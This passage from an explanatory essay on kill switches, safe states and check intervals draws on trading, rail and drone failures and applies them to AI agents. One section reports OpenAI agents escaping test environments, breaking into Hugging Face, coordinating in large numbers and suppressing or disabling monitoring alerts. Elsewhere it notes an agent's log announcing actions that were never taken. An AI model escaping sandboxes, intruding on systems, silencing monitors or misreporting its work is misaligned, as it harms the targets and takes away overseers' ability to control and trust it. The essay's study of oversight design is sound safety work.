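Knight broke both parts of the first requirement, since no firm-wide limit could block an order and nothing checked the orders as they left the router. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. This check would have required no information about Power Peg, and with 212 orders going in and millions coming out, almost any threshold would have caught the problem.

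Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and decided that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. PMON may well have passed such a review, because on an ordinary day it did what it was designed to do, which was to show positions to a person.

Knight could have tested its limit the way train crews test an alerter, by pushing the 33 Account past $2 million in a test system and checking whether the orders stopped. A firm that limits its AI agents should do the same, because it can't tell whether a limit works until something exceeds it.

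Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The accident had already cost the firm more than 30 times that amount, so a lack of financial incentive can hardly explain the missing controls. More likely, the firm had never imagined this failure.

The rule's wording also left some uncertainty about what it required. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, says the SEC had issued no formal guidance, so firms had to learn from the case how it read the rule. One of the SEC's findings was that Knight had no way to halt a system in response to the system's own strange behaviour. WilmerHale thought this and several other findings resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had only proposed.

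### A limit and a button

A European Union requirement is closer to the usual idea of a kill switch. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. It also requires automatic limits on orders before they reach the market.

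An automatic limit acts when a number passes a threshold, whether or not anyone is watching. A cancel-all button works only if someone notices the problem, believes it is serious and accepts the consequences of stopping. Knight's staff had noticed the problem, but the button would have helped only if they had also been willing to press it.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would have left Knight with the positions from its completed trades. If the router had stayed connected, it could also have kept sending new orders. A kill switch therefore has to cut the connection as well as cancel open orders.

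A stop button works even on problems nobody thought to measure. If a trading program is acting on a false news report, its orders may be of normal size and well within every limit, but a person who knows the report is false can still stop them. Firms also need automatic limits for problems that happen too fast for people to stop.

### How long it took to stop OpenAI's agents

A stop button doesn't help operators who don't know that their own system is responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own tests.

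Most of the dates come from OpenAI's incident report. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported for Reuters (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*) that an agent first tried to leave its isolated test environment around 9 July.

| Date in July 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Attack | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
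| 17 | Disclosure | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | Attribution | A security alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its agents on its own systems |
| 20 | Attribution, containment | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, and stops the evaluation they were running |
| 21 | Disclosure | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
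| 23 | Containment | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using that family of models |
| 25 | Containment | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 | Containment | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had found later |

OpenAI acted a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face had already caught and contained it, The Record reported. Knight's staff could see the positions growing from the first minutes, whereas OpenAI was asking Hugging Face, its victim, whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

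Satter and colleagues wrote that the two companies first communicated about the attack around 20 July, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's date of 17 July. The accounts are consistent if the earlier contact was only a customer's routine question. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them.

OpenAI stopped the evaluation within about a day of its alert, but took nine more days to shut down everything else. That suggests it had no single switch for the whole family of models, and perhaps no complete list of where they were running, which an operator needs in order to stop every copy. Knight's trouble started when a technician missed one server, and OpenAI similarly missed one version of its model.

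Later findings make OpenAI's delay look worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own technical report shows that it missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. These signs were warnings like Knight's 97 e-mails, but they came weeks before the harm instead of an hour or two.

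The attack was also larger than the early reports of a single agent suggested. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them took part. The researchers warned that some activity had not been recorded and that they had used other AI agents to help examine the logs.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told it about losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated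 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

According to the same article, the attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A kill switch that waits for an alarm fails if the agent can silence the alarm, which strengthens the case for limits that act by default.

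### Fixed rules for agents that trade

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks losses of control like OpenAI's "could easily occur in financial markets", according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. AI agents already trade in these markets. Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents by September 2026.

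*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rated 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond.

Waiting for a model to decide whether to stop is a problem partly because models are slow. Knight's router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so a halt that waited ten seconds for a model's decision would have let through another 15,000. The model may also be the part of the system at fault. If it is selling everything because it misread the news, it will probably misread the news again when asked whether to stop.

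Seven of the designs have published code, and none of that code enforces a limit on positions or losses outside the model. The code can't place real orders either, so it has little need for such a limit. The danger comes when somebody copies a design into a product that trades real money without adding a limit.

To see what the missing limits might cost, Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position in a stock and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything, and did so again when shown the fake press release that cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

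The researchers then filled a simulated market with agents that made decisions the way the models had. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and the orders arrived at almost the same time. Even without fake news, agents using a model that sold as prices fell deepened a simulated crash from 9.2%, the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3%.

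The trading pause that American exchanges apply to individual shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the headline. Two controls inside each agent's own system but outside its model, a halt that froze orders without consulting the model and a fixed limit on losses, removed both effects. The result held when the researchers varied the simulation's settings in 15 ways.

Real markets contain more varied traders than 400 agents following the same few models, so the sizes of these crashes are weak evidence of what would happen on an actual exchange. Freezing many agents at once could also remove buyers when a market needs them, as happened when firms paused in 2010. But the recommendation to run halts and loss limits on fixed rules outside the model doesn't depend much on the simulation. Knight, whose software used no such model, lost real money because it lacked a similar rule.

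### Counting the harm

A fixed rule has to be based on something measurable. Knight received the number of shares and the price for every trade, so it could in principle calculate its total position at any second. The eventual loss depended on what Knight could get for the shares afterwards, but a large unwanted position was a reliable sign that a loss was coming.

An agent's spending can be totaled in a similar way, so a cap on payments should work about as well as a position limit does for a broker. A company could also cap some other actions that can be counted, for example by letting an agent delete at most 50 files an hour or limiting how many customer records it may open. These caps would catch faults like Knight's, in which software repeats an ordinary action far too many times.

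Caps on the number of actions would not stop an agent from doing one very harmful thing, such as e-mailing private records to the wrong person. A cap low enough to block that e-mail would block every e-mail. Deleting one important file can also do more damage than deleting 49 others.

In the Hugging Face attack, the harm began when the agents first entered a computer without permission. The only sensible limit on such entries is zero. To enforce that limit, a safety device would have to detect an unauthorised entry as it happened.

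## What condition does a stop leave behind?

Alerters, watchdog timers and trading halts all rely on the stopped system having a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm. For a train, that usually means standing still with the brakes on. A halted market can wait until its exchange reopens it with an auction, although traders still carry the risk of their positions.

An aircraft has no safe state in the air, so the American rules on pilots' hours let a tired crew keep flying until they land. A drone can hover, but only until its battery runs out.

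Some safe states last only while something else keeps working. If a stop also cuts off whatever was keeping the system safe, the harm may come later, when people think the problem is over.

### What a drone does when it loses its pilot

The pilot of a large drone flies it from the ground over a radio link. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, identify the loss of this link as a key barrier to flying large drones routinely among other aircraft. If the link is lost, air traffic controllers cannot have the drone moved and must move other aircraft around it. The pilot may also lose contact with the controllers, because designers expect the same link to carry the pilot's voice.

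A link often fades before it fails, like a phone call on a train that is entering a tunnel. The procedure therefore starts by deciding when the link has really gone:

1. The drone waits for a set "decision time". A 2020 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, gives 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and four minutes elsewhere.
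2. If the link is still down, the drone changes its transponder code, a number it broadcasts to radar, to 7400.
3. It continues on its current route for a set period, which gives controllers time to clear its path.
4. It begins its stored plan, which may be to carry on to its destination, divert to another airport or circle at a fixed point.
5. If the link returns, the pilot and controllers agree how to bring the drone back to its flight plan.

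Under American guidance from 2023, a drone already descending towards an airport should fly as far as its last clearance allows, complete any standard arrival route it has joined, go to the starting point of the approach in its flight plan, and land. Controllers would expect much the same of an ordinary aircraft whose radio had failed.

The FAA reserved transponder code 7400 for drones that lose their control link. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* instructs a controller who sees the code to look up that drone's plan and make sure the drone can carry it out.

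The plan for what a drone does when it loses its control link has to be written before take-off. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link* lists the minimum contents as a route, altitudes, places to circle, communications procedures, and points at which to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible.

*Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, a guide to the free PX4 autopilot program for small drones, lists the actions an owner can choose if the drone loses its remote control signal: circle, return, land, switch off the motors or terminate the flight. None of these is always safe. The drone may not have enough battery to return, and it may be over a lake when it has to land. The delay before the drone responds to a lost signal must also be short, because until then it keeps following the pilot's last command.

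When a failsafe triggers, a PX4 drone by default holds its position for a set time before it acts. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, this gives the user time to notice and override the automatic response.

Lost-link procedures for drones assume that the autopilot still works, which is reasonable because losing the radio link does not suggest that the autopilot is faulty. But a timer or alarm may stop an AI agent because the agent itself has gone wrong. In that case, a simple separate program should carry out the shutdown plan instead of the agent.

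Aviation regulators have also been slow to allow flights that depend on these plans. Large military drones need special permission to share American airspace. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the American rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review.

### The train at Lac-Mégantic

At about 10:50 p.m. on 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a freight train for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train held 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. The driver left the lead locomotive's engine running and went to a hotel. Just over two hours later the train derailed in the town at 65 mph and exploded, killing 47 people.

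The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* explains how stopping that engine contributed. The train had three kinds of brake:

- **Hand brakes** are mechanical. Someone tightens them with a wheel, and they need no air.
- **Independent brakes** work only on the locomotives. Air from the engine's compressor holds them on, so they weaken as air leaks out.
- **Automatic brakes** work on every car. A quick fall in pressure in a pipe along the train makes each car apply its brakes with its own stored air, so a burst pipe stops the train.

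The driver tightened the hand brakes on seven vehicles. Railway rules required him to check that the hand brakes alone could hold the train, but he left the independent brakes on during the test, so it could not show whether the hand brakes were enough.

Soon after he left, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine. The board agreed they had to, because oil was feeding the fire. With no engine running, the compressor stopped and air began to leak from the brakes at about one pound per square inch (psi) a minute. By about an hour after the shutdown, the pressure in the independent brakes had fallen from about 70 psi to 27, and the train started to roll.

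| Braking force, in pounds | With the engine running | When the train began to roll |
|---|---|---|
| Hand brakes | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Independent brakes | 215,500 | 97,400 |
| Total | 264,100 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | 146,700 | 146,700 |

### Why the shutdown was not enough to cause it

The train should have been able to stand without an engine. If the driver had tightened enough hand brakes, they would have held it despite the leak. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's full report estimates that he needed 15 to 20, allowing for the extra grip that hand brakes gain when air brakes have already stopped the train. Its *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* gives 17 to 26. The railway's minimum of nine would have been too few.

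Several other defences could have held the train even with seven hand brakes:

| Defence | Why it did not act |
|---|---|
| Automatic brakes | They needed a pressure drop of about 3 psi a minute, and the leak was only 1 |
| Alerter, which on most locomotives applies the brakes when its power is cut | Its wiring ran straight to the battery, so it kept its power when firefighters switched off the breakers |
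| Two locomotives that could restart themselves when air pressure fell | The driver had shut them down by hand, which disabled the feature |
| Another running locomotive | Nobody started one |

A leak three times as fast would probably have triggered the automatic brakes and held the train until morning. The alerter's fault was also common. Cutting the power failed to apply the brakes on five of the eight locomotives the board tested, and no rule required it to.

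The traffic controller knew no engine was running, but he assumed the driver had set enough hand brakes. The railway did not call the driver back, partly because the rest rules would then have delayed the morning departure. Instead, it sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives.

Drivers had parked trains at Nantes before without trouble because they always left a locomotive running. Its air brakes hid the weakness of the hand brakes, which were not really tested until the first night without a running engine. Similarly, an AI agent that restarts a failing program every hour without reporting it can hide a weakness until a timer stops the agent.

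A system that has stopped is not necessarily safe, either. In the derailment, the locomotives broke away from the tank cars and split into two groups, which stopped on an uphill slope beyond the town. After about 90 minutes, the leading group's hand brakes had lost some of their grip as its wheels and brakes cooled, and it rolled back into the other group at about 8 mph.

The board recommended that railways add physical defences against runaways. One such device connects the brake hose to a clamp on the rail, so that any movement of the train, whatever its cause, pulls the hose loose and sets off the emergency brakes.

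### An agent stopped halfway through a database

Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to move 50,000 customer records from an old database to a new one in batches of 1,000. For each batch, the agent adds the old records to a deletion list, copies them to the new database, and then e-mails the customers asking them to choose a new password. It has also scheduled a job to delete everything on the list at midnight and started a helper agent that corrects addresses in the new database.

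A time limit stops the main agent at 11 p.m., when it has copied 600 records from batch 24. At that moment the shop's systems look like this:

| Part of the job | Condition at 11 p.m. |
|---|---|
| New database | 23,600 records |
| Old database | All 50,000 records, since nothing has been deleted yet |
| Deletion list | 24,000 records |
| E-mails | Sent to 23,000 customers |
| Helper agent | Still changing addresses |
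| Scheduled job | Due to run in an hour |

No records are missing when the agent is stopped. At midnight the job deletes the 24,000 listed records, including 400 that the agent never copied, which leaves those 400 customers in neither database. The agent would probably have finished the batch within minutes, so in this case the stop caused the loss.

If the agent had copied each batch before adding it to the list, the same stop would have left 600 spare copies and lost nobody.

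Restarting the agent from the beginning would send 23,000 customers another e-mail and could replace the helper's corrected addresses with the old ones. Like a watchdog restart, it would reset only the agent's temporary memory.

The agent's log is an unreliable record of where it stopped. In its last message, the agent may announce an action that it never took, as in the Harbor tests, or it may be stopped after sending an e-mail but before recording it. Whoever cleans up has to check the databases and the mail service directly.

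Finding everything that is still running can take longer than stopping the main agent, as it did for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

### Transactions, sagas, checkpoints and leases

Computers have always lost power at bad moments, so programmers already have several tools for this problem.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database either completes in full or undoes entirely. The database logs the changes as it makes them. If it crashes halfway, it reads the log when it restarts and reverses the changes from any unfinished transaction. If the agent had copied and listed batch 24 in one transaction, a stop would have left neither the 600 copies nor the entry on the list.

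This is harder because the changes involve two databases. A coordinating program usually asks each database to prepare its changes, and once both agree, it tells them to make the changes permanent. If the coordinator stops between those steps, both databases may have to wait with the affected records locked. Putting the whole job into one transaction would be worse, because customers might be unable to change their details for hours.

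Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed such long jobs in a 1987 paper, *Sagas*. A saga is a series of short transactions, each paired with another that compensates for it. If a trip-booking program reserves a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The compensation need not restore the earlier state exactly. For example, someone else may have failed to get a room while the saga was holding it.

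In the shop's case, the compensation for each batch would remove the new copies and take the old records off the deletion list. The stopped agent cannot do this itself, so a separate program has to keep the record of completed steps and run the compensations. Someone also has to write the compensations before the agent starts, which is hard when the agent chooses its steps as it goes.

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which a job can resume. With one after every batch, the agent could restart at batch 24 instead of batch 1. It might still repeat any work done after the last checkpoint, so each step should be harmless to repeat. For example, the mail service could number every message and skip any number it has already sent. A checkpoint also preserves earlier mistakes, as an agent's own notes do.

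Unlike these tools, a lease would stop the helper agent. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. Each computer holds rights over a file for a limited time and has to renew them. If it crashes, the server doesn't need to contact it, because the rights run out.

The shop could give the main agent's helper and scheduled job permissions that depend on the main agent's permission and expire after ten minutes unless renewed. After a stop at 11 p.m., all of them would lose access by 11:10, so the midnight job would fail and the 400 customers would keep their records. Nobody would need a complete list of what the agent had started. This works like a dead-man switch, and it has the same weakness if any program can send the renewal.

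Leases need clocks that roughly agree, because a computer whose clock runs slow may keep using a right after it has expired. A lease can also cut off work halfway, so leases work best alongside transactions.

### What none of them can undo

All four tools work on records and permissions that somebody controls. Exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 flash crash because they kept the official record of them. Nobody can cancel the e-mails sent to the shop's customers. The shop can send a correction, but some people will already have chosen new passwords, and others will have called to ask whether the message was a fraud.

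Several other effects are just as final:

- a stranger who has read private records cannot forget them
- money may be out of reach once the recipient has withdrawn it
- a deleted file is gone if nobody kept a backup
- a public post may have spread to sites that its author cannot edit

The best protection is to delay irreversible actions. The agent could put its e-mails in an outbox that a separate program releases only after checking that the whole batch has moved. A stop before the release would then leave unsent drafts. Few of the agent actions that Anthropic studied appeared irreversible, so delaying them may not slow most agents much. But some jobs consist mainly of such actions. An agent that answers customers all day would be little use if every reply waited for the end of its run.

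### When stopping is the better default

For most agents, stopping is better than carrying on unchecked. Much of their work is drafts, research and undeployed code changes, and a half-finished draft harms no one. An agent can usually resume after a stop, but letting it run may add to the damage, as happened with Knight Capital's router. Even at Nantes, it would not have been sensible to leave the burning engine running.

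The exception is an agent whose continued work keeps something from failing, as the compressor's did. An agent might be moving traffic away from a failing server, or selling off a risky position in small pieces. Stopping it could be worse than letting a moderately unreliable agent continue. Before such a run, the operator needs to ask what would happen if the agent stopped at the worst possible moment. They could find out by stopping it at random points on a copy of the system, a test that would have revealed the problem with the shop's deletion list.

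People are also reluctant to use a stop that does a lot of damage. If every expired timer left a corrupted database, users would set longer limits or switch the timer off. Tools that reduce this damage therefore make people more likely to stop an agent early.

A short grace period would help with routine stops. When its time runs out, the agent could get two minutes to finish its current batch but not start another. This is similar to a drone pausing to hold its position. But an agent that is evading its controls could use those two minutes to continue, so a security alarm should stop it immediately and a separate program should clean up.

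An agent with continuous duties needs a replacement more than it needs a stop. Long flights carry relief pilots because nobody can pause the flight. Similarly, an agent that keeps a server running could hand over to a person or a simpler program before its permission expires. If nobody has arranged a replacement, the operator has a good reason not to start the agent.

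## How do engineers choose the length of an interval, and can it be done for AI agents?

A clean stop is still useless if it comes after the harm. Engineers start from how quickly a fault can do damage and work backwards to how often they need to check for it:

time to detect the fault + time to react < time until the fault does intolerable harm

If a device checks at regular intervals, a fault that begins just after a check can go undetected for the whole interval. The longest safe interval is therefore the time a fault takes to cause harm minus the time needed to react. The American alerter rule sets its allowance as a distance, about two-thirds of a mile.

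### The interval in the car-safety standard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "fault-tolerant time interval" for the time until harm. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that time.

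*FTTI* (2024), an anonymous online tutorial, uses 500 milliseconds as its example interval for unintended acceleration. The interval is this short because a car that wrongly accelerates at 3 metres per second squared gains about 3 mph in half a second and travels 0.4 metres farther than its driver intended. After two seconds it has gained 13 mph and 6 metres, which is enough to hit the car in front.

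Engineers then divide the half-second between the steps of the response. With invented figures, the division might look like this:

| Step | Check every 200 ms | Check every 400 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for the next check | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Confirm that the fault is real | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Close the throttle | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 400 ms | 600 ms |

The slower schedule fails even though every part of it works. Texas Instruments (2024) applies the same reasoning in a safety manual for its microcontrollers, which says that checks must be frequent enough for the chip to detect a fault and reach a safe state within the interval.

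Deciding when the harm begins is harder. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019), ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but judge subjectively when it became dangerous. They propose scoring the danger from 0 to 100, using measures such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Somebody would still have to choose a threshold for the score, and engineers would then introduce a fault on purpose and time how long the score takes to pass it.

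This method works because the same physics applies to a car on a test track and on a motorway. No comparable law connects an AI agent's actions to the harm they cause.

### How often to test a safety device

A safety device can fail silently. An emergency brake with a stuck valve looks like a working one until someone needs it, so engineers test such devices at intervals. The standard approximation for how often one will fail when needed is:

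average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nothing reveals before the next test, and T is the time between tests. The formula follows in three steps:

1. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device has failed is zero.
2. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.
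3. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, and its average over the interval is half of that.

For a device that fails once in a million hours and has a yearly test:

```
λ = 1 ÷ 1,000,000 per hour
T = 8,760 hours
λT/2 = 8,760 ÷ 2,000,000 = about 0.0044
```

The device would fail about once in every 230 times that someone needed it. Monthly tests would improve this to about once in 2,700.

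Testing too often also reduces availability if the device is out of service during each test. The calculation in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes therefore includes the time lost to tests and repairs. If a test takes an hour, this device is available for the most time when the interval is √(2 × 1 hour ÷ λ), or about 1,400 hours, roughly two months.

The MIT notes also account for defects that the test does not check for. If there is a 1% chance that the device has one, it will fail about 1.4% of the time with yearly tests and about 1.0% with weekly tests, so testing 52 times as often lowers the failure rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. The automatic horn reset the alerter at Hoxie, a defect that the crew's usual test would probably not have shown.

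The formula is accurate only if the failure rate is constant and known, and the test finds the fault. Chips come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Infineon, a chip maker, states that random faults occur only in hardware. To be 95% confident that such a fault occurs less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about three million operating hours without one. With 10,000 similar chips in service, that takes under two weeks. Software faults, by contrast, come from design mistakes, so a program may run for years and then fail every time it meets a particular input.

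The formula could apply to the hardware that cuts off an AI agent. For the agent itself, λT/2 instead approximates the share of its time that it spends working wrongly before a check catches it, because an agent that has gone wrong can do harm immediately, even if no demand occurs. An agent that goes wrong once in 100 hours and is checked every two hours would spend about 1% of its time working wrongly.

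### An illustrative interval for an agent

Engineers can use the detect-and-react rule to set an agent's interval without knowing its failure rate, if they can estimate how fast losses could grow. In a hypothetical example, an agent that issues customer refunds takes 20 consequential actions a minute, each of which can lose at most $50. Its owner can tolerate a loss of $5,000 and needs two minutes to stop it.

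```
Fastest possible loss:    20 × $50 = $1,000 a minute
Time to lose $5,000:      5 minutes
Time to stop the agent:   2 minutes
Longest interval:         5 − 2 = 3 minutes
```

This calculation is cautious because it assumes that the agent goes wrong immediately after a check and that every action after that loses the full $50.

The two-minute reaction time must include everything that happens while the agent is still acting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent continues while a person considers whether to approve its work, the rejection may come after the work has taken effect. If the owner spends ten minutes reading the log while refunds go out, the reaction time is 12 minutes and no interval is short enough. If the timer pauses the agent before the owner starts reading, those ten minutes only delay the work.

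Running several copies at once uses up the five minutes quickly:

| Copies | Fastest possible loss | Time to lose $5,000 | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 a minute | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | $2,000 a minute | 2.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 10 | $10,000 a minute | 30 seconds | None |

With ten copies, even an owner who spotted the first bad refund instantly would lose up to $20,000 in the two minutes it takes to stop them. Knight Capital had the same problem when its router built up unwanted trades at about $2.5 million a second.

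The owner therefore has to limit the actions themselves. The payment system could give all ten copies a shared budget of 100 refunds and refuse any more until a person has checked. Because the system blocks excess refunds before they happen, reaction time no longer matters and the copies could run for a week. Limiting the rate of refunds is less practical, because a two-hour interval would be safe only if the ten copies together lost no more than about $41 a minute, which is less than the value of one refund.

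The ten-copy case assumes that all the copies go wrong together. If they failed separately and rarely, there would usually be only one faulty copy at a time, and three minutes might be enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary for the car-safety standard, defines a "common cause failure" as the failure of two or more parts from a single event or root cause. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions are obvious candidates for this kind of failure, since the same misleading message could make them all fail.

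An eleventh copy would be a poor checker for the same reason. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and raises a fault if they differ by 5°C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the comparison does not detect the drift.

### Can anyone put a ceiling on the loss?

The refund example is unusually easy because a payment system can refuse any refund over $50. An agent that sends e-mails or handles medical records has no such limit on each action, and a single action might cause a greater loss than its owner could tolerate. The time until intolerable harm is then zero, so no interval is short enough.

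These actions have to be checked before the agent takes them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that a checkpoint after a payment, a message or a change to a record "records consent too late".

Some mistakes do little harm at first. A wrong line of code does very little harm until a company puts the program into use, so a coding agent that cannot release its own work could reasonably run for many hours. In that case, the natural time to check the work is just before release, however long the agent has been running.

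### How often do agents go wrong?

If nobody can put a useful ceiling on the loss, the owner needs to know how likely a failure is. Researchers have begun to measure this. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents' goals conflict with the rules they must follow. Of 9,017 decisions, 270 (about 3%) were failures.

These failures were not independent. Models that took account of an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. Yan and colleagues found the same in recorded sessions of coding agents, though they relied on their own labels of what counted as an error, and the test sessions contained only 52 errors. In one session, an agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that some setup was missing,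 although it had already seen that setup in a file.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, which doesn't hold when errors cluster. Clustering is also a reason to shorten the interval after an error, because another is more likely to follow.

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Ord's constant-rate model implies evenly spaced checks, but he withdrew it in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve and found that the rate fell with task length for every AI model. That would favour frequent checks early in a run and fewer later.

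Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one, and that half of its tasks are hard. Of the runs still going at the start of each hour, about 28% fail in the first hour, 21% in the second and 15% in the third. The overall rate falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, even though the rate within each task is constant.

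Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. Zhao used them to analyse METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. In an older set of the data, the runs suggested a rising rate for five leading models. In a newer set, they suggested a rising rate for nine of ten leading models, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent, and that a long task behaves like a short one that carries on for longer. Testing the second assumption requires giving agents the same task at several lengths.

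So the data do not yet show whether the gaps between checks should grow or shrink during a run.

Rare failures are the hardest to estimate, and they matter most for safety. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on task horizons, could not confidently measure the length of task that agents complete 95% of the time. Ord compared two curves that fit the data about equally well. The length of task that agents complete 99% of the time was 20 times as long under one curve as under the other, for example 20 minutes instead of one.

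Developers also replace models often. To be 95% confident that an agent has a serious failure less than once in 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours of operation without one. A hundred copies running at once could reach that total in little more than a day, but the company would have to repeat the test for each new model or kind of work.

### Would the check find the fault?

The refund calculation also assumes that every check succeeds. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people review agents' work on five tasks each. In 5 of the 40 trials, the person failed to identify an error. In two of these, this was because the mistake was debatable, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, people noticed an odd result in a cooking game but could not find where it began, partly because they had expected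 the agent to correct itself.

If a check can miss a fault, the interval must be shorter. For a second check to catch what the first one missed, two intervals plus the refund agent's two-minute stop would have to fit within five minutes, so the interval would fall from three minutes to 90 seconds. No interval helps with a fault that every check will miss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take.

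Zhou and colleagues also built the closest thing to an interval calculator for agents. It uses the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time people need to check a result, find an error and have the agent redo the work. Working backwards from the last step, it chooses the checkpoints that minimize total time. Checking only at the end is slow when errors are common, and even an agent that is 95% reliable at each step would complete a 30-step task without error only about one time in five.

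In a test with 48 people, checkpoints chosen this way cut the time to complete tasks by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But the agents were simulated and the researchers set their accuracy, so the calculator's most important input was already known. The calculator also minimises time on the assumption that the agent can redo a wrong step. That assumption is reasonable for shopping baskets and image editing, but not for an agent that may have sent somebody's private records to a stranger.

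*Cadence* (2026) tested different intervals by having an AI monitor inspect a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and give it advice. Runs that were already in trouble solved 24% of their problems when checked every three steps and 14% when checked every 15. Runs that were going well solved at least 88% at every interval. No single interval suited both groups, but checking every three steps did little harm to the success rate of the runs that were going well. Human checks would cost far more than automatic ones.

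### Fixed limits when the numbers are unknown

Someone who cannot estimate any of these quantities might still do better with a crude limit than with none, and engineers use crude limits too. *Motor vehicle safety standards*, a reprint of an American regulatory notice, describes a rule that the throttle must return to idle within a set time if part of the accelerator control comes apart. The limit is one second for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds and two seconds for heavier ones, and it does not vary with traffic. In severe cold the limit is three seconds. Runaway cars are at least as dangerous in the cold, so the extra time presumably reflects how fast a cold throttle can close.

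A rough guess at the failure rate can also give a reasonable interval when failures only waste time. Suppose an agent goes wrong about once in 50 hours, and each check pauses it for 15 minutes. The square-root formula gives a check every five hours, with about 10% of the agent's time lost to pauses and wasted work. If the true failure rate is four times as high, the best interval is two and a half hours and the loss is 20%. Keeping the five-hour interval would raise the loss to 25%, only five percentage points more.

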